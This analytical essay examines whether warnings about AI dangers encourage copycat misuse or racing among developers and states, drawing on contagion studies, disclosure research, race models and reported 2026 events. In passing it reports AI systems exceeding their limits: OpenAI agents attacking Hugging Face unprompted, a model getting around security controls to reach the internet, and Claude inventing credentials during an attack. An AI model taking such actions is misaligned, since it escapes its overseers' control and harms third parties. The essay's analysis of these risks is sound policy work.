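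The message is probably genuine. It came from one of two used computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001, and the *Journal* said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. According to Cullison's later account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), the computers cost $1,100 and had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. The desktop held nearly a thousand documents, and al-Zawahiri had been its main user. *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a Fox News report from the time, describes the seller as a looter who said he got the desktop after an American bombing raid.

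The message could be genuine and still be wrong about why al-Qaeda became interested. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that "the enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. But al-Zawahiri doesn't name him in the passage. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That would also be an effect of publicity, but of publicity about an attack rather than a warning.

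Al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction in any case. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition that bin Laden regarded as a religious duty. Bin Laden had said so publicly in 1998, a year before the memo. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a man who claimed to have sat on the group's ruling council. According to him, al-Qaeda's leaders hoped such weapons would deter the United States, and they tried to get nuclear weapons first. So American warnings may have influenced which weapon al-Qaeda considered, but they probably didn't create its wish for one.

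The warnings also did not give the group the skill to make the weapons. The programme's first budget was $2,000–4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, after which al-Zawahiri dismissed him. Warnings that overstated how easy the weapons were to make may even have led the group to waste its time. AI misuse could be different, because a capable AI system may provide some of the skill that an imitator lacks.

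### Hijackings and mass shootings

The memo is one case, so it can't show how often publicity leads to imitation. Researchers studying contagion try to measure this by checking whether one attack makes another more likely soon afterwards.

Robert Holden (1986) used a mathematical model to estimate how many new attempts each US aircraft hijacking from 1968 to 1972 generated. He separated hijackers who wanted to go somewhere, often Cuba, from those who mainly wanted money or other concessions. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports his results. They are given here with later estimates for shootings from *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015).

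| Earlier event | Further events it generated | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hijacking for transport | 0.75 attempts | Median delay of 60 days |
| Successful hijacking for extortion | 2 attempts | Median delay of 44 days |
| Mass killing with guns | 0.30 | Average effect lasted 13 days |
| School shooting | 0.22 | Average effect lasted 13 days |
| Mass shooting with three or fewer killed | 0.28, not significant | Average effect lasted 38 days |

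Holden attributed 53% of transport hijacking attempts and 85% of extortion attempts to contagion. Successful hijackings encouraged only attempts of the same type, and failed ones had no contagion effect. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 and escaped by parachute, and a rash of similar hijackings followed.

Only successes inspired more attempts, so whether hijackings multiply depends on the success rate. If 60% of extortion attempts succeed, the two attempts that follow each success will produce 1.2 successes on average, and hijackings will multiply. If only 40% succeed, the average falls to 0.8 and the series dies out. Better security could therefore prevent not only the hijackings it directly stops but also those they would have inspired.

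Dugan and colleagues studied a longer period, covering 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003. They also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of failures. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts. But the security measures and laws they tested deterred ordinary hijackers and had no clear effect on terrorists, so measures that discourage opportunists may not deter determined groups.

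For shootings, Towers and colleagues used lists of 232 mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, of which 176 involved guns, and 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. A mass killing here means at least four people murdered. Their model splits the number of events expected on a given day into two parts:

expected events = baseline + N × (sum of the fading effects of all earlier events)

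The baseline follows slow changes in how often the events happen. N is the average number of new events that each event triggers, and an event's effect fades exponentially over time. For mass killings with guns, this model fitted the dates better than a model with no contagion, and the plausible range for N was 0.12 to 0.56.

They suggest that shootings with fewer deaths are too common to be sensational, which would explain why contagion wasn't significant for those shootings. But the estimate gives little support to that explanation, because at 0.28 it is almost the same as the estimate for mass killings with guns, only much less precise. They also didn't measure news coverage. The lack of geographic clustering is what one would expect if national news spread the contagion, but it is indirect evidence.

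Other researchers have not found the same effect. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no clustering of mass killings beyond chance. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increased coverage, but that coverage had little detectable effect on shootings in the short term. Some killers do appear to have modelled themselves on earlier ones, but this can happen without noticeably changing the national rate.

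### Common causes, and how to rule them out

Attacks can also cluster because they have the same cause. For example, a run of successful hijackings may be due to poor airport security, which would attract hijackers even if none of them had read about the others. A baseline that changes slowly, like the one in the shootings model, can account for a gradual trend but not for a cause that lasts only a week or two.

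Studies of terrorism have the same problem. If a group's leader releases a video threatening more attacks, newspapers will write about it and attacks may follow, but the articles needn't have caused them. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, tried to avoid this problem by using changes in coverage that had nothing to do with terrorists. When a natural disaster strikes the United States, the *New York Times* has less space for a bombing in another country, but a hurricane in Florida shouldn't otherwise affect what a militant group in the Philippines does next week.

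He applied this to 61,132 attack days (days on which a country suffered at least one terrorist attack) in 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. He first estimated how much American disasters reduced the paper's coverage of attacks abroad, then used only that part of the variation in coverage to predict the number of attacks in the same country over the next seven days. One additional article led to about 1.4 more attacks, with about three casualties. This is a large effect, since the average attack day was followed by five attacks within a week.

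The size of the increase is less certain. *Blowing Things Up*, an earlier version of Jetter's research, put it at 11–15% per article, whereas 1.4 attacks would be 28% of the average. Jetter found no sign that terrorists who got less coverage merely postponed their attacks.

The method works only if disasters affect later attacks through coverage alone. That may not hold, because the terrorism database relies on news reports and could record fewer later attacks when a disaster fills the news. This probably matters less for large attacks, which local papers would cover anyway. It is also unclear how many of the additional attacks were imitations. They happened in the same country within days, so many may have come from groups that already planned to strike and wanted to use the attention while it lasted. The study is therefore better evidence that publicity rewards terrorists than that it leads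 new people to imitate them.

### Does the method matter?

The closest comparison between reporting an event and reporting how it happened comes from suicide research. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined the results of earlier studies. In the period after news of a celebrity's suicide, typically about a month, suicides rose by 13%. When the news included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reporting on suicide in general, rather than on a celebrity's death, had no clear effect.

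These figures fit the idea that both prominence and detail matter, but they don't prove that leaving out the method would lower the effect from 30% to 13%. The 13% covers all suicides and the 30% only one method, and some people may have switched methods. The effect can also cross borders. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* notes that researchers documented excess deaths in Canada and Australia after the American actor Robin Williams died.

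Crime research supports the same conclusion. *When severe violence becomes a script* reviews the work of Ray Surette, who concluded that copycat crime is more common when offenders want something practical, such as money, and the media supply usable instructions. It is rarer in violence that expresses anger or despair. Most fraud and hacking is done for practical gain, so AI misuse that is described in detail may be easier to copy than a shooting.

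### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Computer security researchers have faced this problem for decades, because they must decide whom to tell when they find a flaw in a program. Publishing the flaw alerts both users and attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before a flaw was public. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited this way. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their number rose between twofold and 100,000-fold.

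So secrecy hadn't protected the victims, but disclosure brought in far more attackers. The size of the increase may not be typical, because the study covered only flaws that attackers already knew how to use. A flaw that nobody has exploited, or that takes rare skills to exploit, could attract much less interest.

Disclosure also gets software flaws fixed sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a software company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Once a flaw is public, customers know they are exposed and the company can no longer put off fixing it. A common compromise is to tell the company privately and publish after a deadline, so that it has time to release a fix first.

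But attackers can work out a flaw from its fix. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks jumped after companies fixed flaws that had not been public, presumably for this reason. Users who were slow to install the fix were then worse off than before.

How well this carries over to AI depends on who can make the repair. If people misuse a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can block the technique for everyone at once, perhaps before announcing anything. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't change the copies people already have. An announcement would then help imitators just as much but lead to much less repair.

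### What developers have published about AI misuse

AI developers already publish accounts of how people misuse their systems. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

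Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September, about three weeks after it published the first case. There are better explanations for this timing than imitation. Both groups had access to the same increasingly capable tool, and a state-backed group probably didn't need to read about the first case to think of using it. Anthropic was also looking for this kind of misuse by then, so it may have become better at finding it.

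These reports describe individual cases, so they can't show whether publication raised the number of attempts. Developers have much of the data needed to find out. Using the same detection method, a company could count attempts at one kind of misuse in its records before and after a report, and compare them with attempts at another kind that it had found but not yet made public. If both rose equally, better models or more users would be a likely cause. If only the publicised kind rose, imitation would be more plausible. The comparison would still miss people who moved to a competitor's model or to one running on their own computers.

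The November report also included information that might discourage imitators. Claude had sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public. The hijacking studies suggest that failed hijackings inspire far fewer attempts than successful ones, so describing an attack's failures could make a warning safer as well as more accurate. But the attackers still broke into some of their targets, and most news coverage led with that.

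### A bare alert or a detailed one

A bare alert might say only that criminals are using AI in a serious new kind of attack and that governments need to act together. A detailed one might also name the AI system, the weakness the attackers exploited and the steps they took.

A bare alert would give imitators less to work with, but they would still learn that the attack was possible and that an international body considered it an emergency. That could matter to someone who wants fame or is choosing between several kinds of crime. It would matter much less to a foreign intelligence service, which probably has its own experts and sources. People who had never considered such an attack would learn the most, but they are also the least likely to be able to carry it out, unless the AI can do most of the work for them.

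Withholding the details of an attack may protect the public from amateurs but leave it exposed to attackers who already know the method, because defenders need those details too. A hospital that hears only that "AI attacks" are increasing doesn't know what to fix. Some security specialists criticised Anthropic's November report for leaving out the technical traces that would have let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them.

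Even if an alert leaves out the method, the details may soon come out. Journalists and researchers would try to find out what had happened, and the secrecy would be a sign that the method was worth finding. If the details came out before defenders had repaired the weakness, attacks would increase, as they did after software disclosures, but the repair would not come any sooner.

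## Would a danger warning make rival AI developers slow down or speed up?

An official AI alert would reach other AI developers as well as criminals. It would probably speed developers up if they learned from it that a valuable capability exists and that they could catch up with the leader. It might slow them down if it convinced them that the technology could ruin its own makers and they could see their rivals slowing too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a new model was unusually dangerous, and neither announcement visibly slowed anyone. The pauses that year mostly followed incidents in which AI agents had got past the limits set on them.

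### What a rival learns

Suppose an international body announces that one company's model can break into well-defended computers without human help. A competitor learns that this is possible, so money spent on trying is less likely to be wasted. It also learns which company did it, and so whose staff to hire and whose methods to study. If test results come out, it learns how far behind it is. The announcement can therefore act as a *race signal*, a statement that rivals read as evidence that they must develop a technology faster.

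The competitor may also learn how risky the model is, for example that it attacked systems nobody had asked it to attack. That could make the competitor more careful, but mainly if it expects the danger to threaten its own business and not just strangers' computers.

### Two teams and a choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

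A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 2, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.0, and B can win by cutting its own safety to 0.1. A then cuts to 0.35, B cuts to 0.04, and so on. The cutting stops when A reaches 0.3, the size of its lead, because B can't beat A's score of 1.2 even with no precautions, and A wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

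If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice at these values is a safety level of half that capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is 25%. That chance is nearly three times as high when the teams know how close they are.

Suppose instead that B's capability is 0.3. If A knows this, it can take full precautions and still win, so the risk is zero. If A doesn't know, it chooses 0.75 as before and runs a 25% risk. Disclosure therefore increases the risk when the race is close but reduces it when one developer is far ahead.

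Armstrong and his colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities, which give these results:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know only their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
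| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Know nothing" here means a team doesn't even know its own strength. With two teams and µ = 2, a fully careful team with e = 1 that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

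The third row is an exception to the rule that more information means more danger. When rivals are less hostile and skimping on safety gives a bigger advantage, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

Judging by the last row, the number of competitors may matter more than what they know about each other. At these values, revealing capabilities raises the risk in a two-team race from 33% to 42%, but adding three teams raises it to 67% whether or not capabilities are revealed. A warning that draws new companies into the race could therefore do more harm than one that shows existing rivals how their capabilities compare. There are many possible entrants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people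 who dismissed safety concerns.

The teams in the model, though, already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so the model leaves out what a warning might teach them about the risk.

### When luck decides the race

The highest score always wins in that model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance:

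P(A wins) = exp(m × A's score) / [exp(m × A's score) + exp(m × B's score)]

Here m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead wins. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness is high, which in their main example means above m = 6. Below that, rivals who learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners to take the risk, and rivals who learn they are far apart still relax. But they also found that risk rises if the losers of the race can cause disasters too. That seems likely with AI, because a company can lose control of a model without finishing first.

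They illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases.

| | Rivals knew where they stood | Rivals did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Sputnik, 1957: the United States sped up | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: rivals did not race |
| Large gap | Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states stayed out | Soviet missile claims, 1957: the United States built up |

The missile case shows the danger of boasting. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. In fact, by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. An AI company that exaggerates its lead to discourage competitors could make them speed up instead.

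The cases support the theory less well than they seem to. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have rushed if the Soviets had proved their missile claims. But the Soviets did prove their lead in satellites that same month, and the United States rushed to catch up. In the model, this happened because the satellite gap was small, but that was much easier to see after the first American satellite went up four months later. South Africa may also have avoided a race because few of its neighbours could have joined one.

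Other research gives more reason to doubt that a laggard who knows its position will relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a more hostile one may take the risk.

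For AI, much depends on whether small leads last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had accelerated since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. If he is right, a company with a slightly better model can use it to pull further ahead, which is close to what high decisiveness means. Publishing detailed comparisons of rivals' capabilities would then be riskier than it was a few years ago.

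### Silence also sends a signal

Withholding research can alert rivals to it. American physicists began to withhold their results on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

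His letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British bomb research since 1941. But his reasoning was sound, and he didn't need spies to reach his conclusion. He could infer it from the physicists' silence only because they had published freely before.

Something similar could have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits flaws in software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, but a few large companies were already using it in March. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) shows that the number of software flaws disclosed in the products of Anthropic's partners nearly doubled in March. Anyone following the public records might have guessed that these companies had a new tool, although one unusual month could also be chance. Guessing became unnecessary when details of the model leaked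 on about 26 March.

An international body that knows of a dangerous AI capability can't assume that staying silent would keep rival developers from learning about it. It would have to compare the effect of an announcement with the effect of leaks, rumours and guesses, which may exaggerate the leading developer's advantage.

### What happened after the Mythos announcement?

Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Rivals learned from this that a model could do in hours or days what had taken skilled researchers weeks, and that Anthropic hadn't specifically trained it to do so. The ability came from better general reasoning about code, so competitors could expect to gain it by improving their own general models.

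They also learned how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the best public models. On a US government test of whether models can build working attacks, it scored 57.2. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7, and Anthropic's own best public model scored 38.1.

On 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI classed its new model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. Anthropic's announcement may have spurred OpenAI on, but large models take many months to build, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to improve its models anyway. The release does show that a company may still sell a model it has itself labelled dangerous. By 6 November OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to a headline carried with *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*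 (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The danger of Mythos didn't deter customers. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Mosk found that the large firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, but it suggests that the model helped protect the partners.

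Mosk's paper also has an example of competitors backing away from a much stronger rival. Independent researchers who earn money by finding flaws in big companies' software had no access to Mythos. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Researchers didn't leave the business or take obvious risks to keep up, which fits the idea that a wide, visible gap reduces competition. But they could easily move to other code, while an AI developer that falls behind may have no comparable alternative.

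Share prices are harder to read. The largest moves on record were among companies that sell computer security.

| Date in 2026 | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Press reports of the Mythos leak | CrowdStrike −7%, Palo Alto Networks −6% |
| After 7 April | Anthropic names both as partners | CrowdStrike +6.2%, Palo Alto Networks nearly +5% |
| 9–10 April | No clear new trigger | CrowdStrike −7%, Cloudflare more than −13% |
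| 1–21 May | Rally across the sector | CrowdStrike +46%, Palo Alto Networks +38% |

The March and early April figures are from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, and the later ones are from another report on Webull. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* also noted that stocks fell after the launch, which was surprising because so many leading companies had joined the project.

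Investors apparently couldn't decide whether Mythos would replace security products or increase demand for them. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, reported the view of the investment bank Stephens that such models might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for security. On that view, the March fall was a mistake and the May rally corrected it. But none of these figures is adjusted for the movement of the wider market, as it would be in an event study, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. The figures are also weak evidence about a race between AI developers, because the companies in the table are mostly the developers' suppliers and customers. No comparable study of share prices appears to exist for OpenAI's classification of Astra.

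### Is the danger label an advertisement?

Calling a model "too dangerous to release" also implies that it is better than anything competitors sell, so the label is useful to the company that applies it, whether or not the company is sincere. Partners can benefit too. On the day Mythos launched, CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) said the model mattered for every enterprise, then promoted what CrowdStrike could offer that no other partner could.

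Critics made the same complaint about Amodei's September essay, which called on the whole industry to slow down. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, though he chose to take it at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leading company gains from an industry-wide slowdown even if its warning is sincere, because its lead lasts longer.

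Amodei replies that Anthropic has warned about AI risks for years, even when people accused it of hype or of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. He also says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The independent test results and Mosk's findings are better evidence than his word, and they show that the claims about Mythos were broadly true. But true claims can still be good advertising, and rivals could also learn from the tests how far behind they were.

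A more serious criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing itself, whatever it says about safety. Amodei partly accepts this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. Nobody can check that properly, because it would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

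An international body would have no product to sell, so its warning would look less like self-promotion than a developer's would, but it could still advertise the company whose model it described.

### Who slowed down, and why?

By mid-August some people thought a slowdown had begun. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. People were already using the phrase "pacing the frontier" by then, which is also the name of an open letter that Amodei's essay links to.

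Amodei published his essay on September 12, eleven days after OpenAI rated Astra Critical. His two main reasons for slowing down were the acceleration in AI research and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers. The rating was not one of his main reasons. He also wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

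Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. All four are American-owned. The U.S. and Chinese governments both rejected the idea.

A small example shows why companies might be willing to slow down together but not alone. Suppose that racing against a slow rival is worth 100 to a developer, and going slow while the rival races is worth 20. If both go slow, the outcome is worth 60 to each, and if both race, it is worth 50 to each. If anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

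| Chance of disaster | The developer's choice | Value if the rival goes slow | Value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Go slow | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | Race | 90 | 45 |
| 50% | Go slow | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | Race | 50 | 25 |

If both developers think the chance of disaster is 10%, each does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If a warning convinces both that the chance is 50%, going slow becomes the better choice when the rival goes slow, but racing is still better when the rival races. So a credible warning can make cooperation possible, but it can't make the developers trust each other. In this example the warning also has to raise their estimate of the risk a lot, because a developer that thought the chance was 30% would still prefer to race.

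*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma overestimate the benefits of racing and forget that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If so, the real numbers may be closer to those in the lower half of the table, and a milder warning could be enough to slow developers down.

Trust is difficult because outsiders can't see most of what a developer does. After the September essay, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That could make things worse, because rivals would take longer to see a company's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such a delay and finds that a longer one makes breaking an agreement more tempting,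 because the cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

Amodei's first proposed step would address this problem by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with almost the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

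OpenAI paused later in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Yicai reported that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI gave no figure in that account, so outsiders can't tell how large the disadvantage was.

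Anthropic's pause is the better evidence that a developer can slow down without an accident forcing it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained leading model for research on improving future ones. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

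UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives details that make Anthropic's delay look like more than publicity. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the model to making it safer, more than 100 other staff will follow, and the company has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion in its share sale, so critics can't call it a trick to raise that money, though the sale did leave the company better able to afford a delay.

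Anthropic was at or near the front when it stopped, so its rivals probably can't overtake it in six weeks. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress on security by January. If Anthropic extended it while a close competitor kept training, that would be much stronger evidence that concern about risk can outweigh the pressure to race.

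## Can emergency language turn AI into a contest between states?

Emergency language can worsen rivalry over AI, but it didn't start that rivalry. American companies and politicians were describing AI as a race with China well before the warnings of September 2026. That month, UN officials and 22 governments asked for joint control of AI, while leaders in Washington said a halt would make the United States lose its lead. The Chinese government accepted that AI might escape human control, but Chinese state media treated the American call to slow down as a way to hold China back.

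### How an issue becomes a question of survival

*Securitization* is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority names a threat and something it could destroy. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take steps that people would normally resist, such as closing schools or suspending a law.

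The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Wæver worried about governments invoking security because it lets them set aside legal limits and democratic procedures.

Whoever declares an emergency has little control over how others respond. After WHO declared Ebola an emergency in 2014, 42 states put up barriers that it had advised against. Unlike Ebola, powerful AI is something many governments want, so they could also respond to a warning about it by trying to build it first.

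*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, predicts that people accept alarming claims more readily when they have no experience to compare them with. A programmer who uses an AI system every day can judge whether it seems dangerous, but hardly anyone can do that for a secret military model. If the prediction is right, states that move advanced AI into classified programmes will make alarm about it harder to question.

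### Humanity or the nation?

Emergency language is more likely to turn AI into a contest between states when the speaker wants to protect the nation, because the threat is then a rival's AI and the remedy is to stay ahead. If the speaker wants to protect humanity, the threat is AI itself, and the obvious remedy is for states to limit it together. Racing to stay ahead makes AI itself more dangerous if haste leads developers to build systems they can't control.

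Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, centred his work on this choice. His dissertation examines why states keep failing to act together against threats to everyone, according to the abstracts collected in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argues that no world body can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers decide, and that they put national power first when they fear each other more than the shared threat.

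Sears thought three conditions determine which fear prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what political leaders personally believe about the threat. He applied this to the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

In 2026 all three conditions seem to favour rivalry. Chinese developers have been catching up, companies that want to beat China have access to the White House, and President Trump talks about AI as something to win. This fits the theory, but conditions this broad would fit many outcomes, and it is easy to pick supporting facts afterwards.

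Appeals to national interest and to humanity can also overlap, because people can argue that their nation has to win for humanity's sake. An appeal to humanity can also serve the powerful. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy that puts humanity's survival first. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, asked in response whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Chinese commentators have since made a similar complaint about American AI companies.

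### What WHO's emergency powers add

An international body can also gain power from the alarms it raises. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes how this happened at WHO. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO broke its habit of never criticising members by publicly criticising China for suppressing information, and it issued travel warnings without a mandate. Its members regarded the response as a success and wrote emergency powers into the 2005 Regulations.

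Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call the next step the *emergency trap*. A body that already has emergency powers faces fewer obstacles to declaring another emergency and more pressure to do so.

The main example is H1N1 influenza in 2009. In early May, WHO removed from its website a statement that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths and illness, and on 11 June it declared a pandemic. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if that happened, and the declaration directly activated eleven of those contracts. Governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. WHO kept the names of its expert committee secret until the emergency was over, and many members turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited.

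WHO's later record gives less support to the idea of a trap. Its committees never recommended declaring an emergency over MERS and declined three times to recommend one over Ebola in eastern DRC, so having emergency powers doesn't seem to have compelled WHO to use them. But the vaccine contracts are a useful warning. Unlike the Ebola aid funds, they triggered payments automatically after an official announcement, and the money went to the companies selling the vaccines. Poorer countries couldn't afford the recommended vaccines.

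*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) extends the argument to the UN Security Council and the European Union, which also stretched the limits of their powers in large crises. A great power leading in AI could reasonably hesitate to give an international body similar powers over it, even if it believed every warning.

### Who calls AI a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, wrote about the dangers of race rhetoric in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that US-associated actors created and promoted almost all of the story of a US-China race to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to artificial general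 intelligence is mostly between American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the companies' methods, which included newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. The investor Marc Andreessen, arguing against safety regulation, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who cited the race with China as a reason to stop US states from making their own AI rules.

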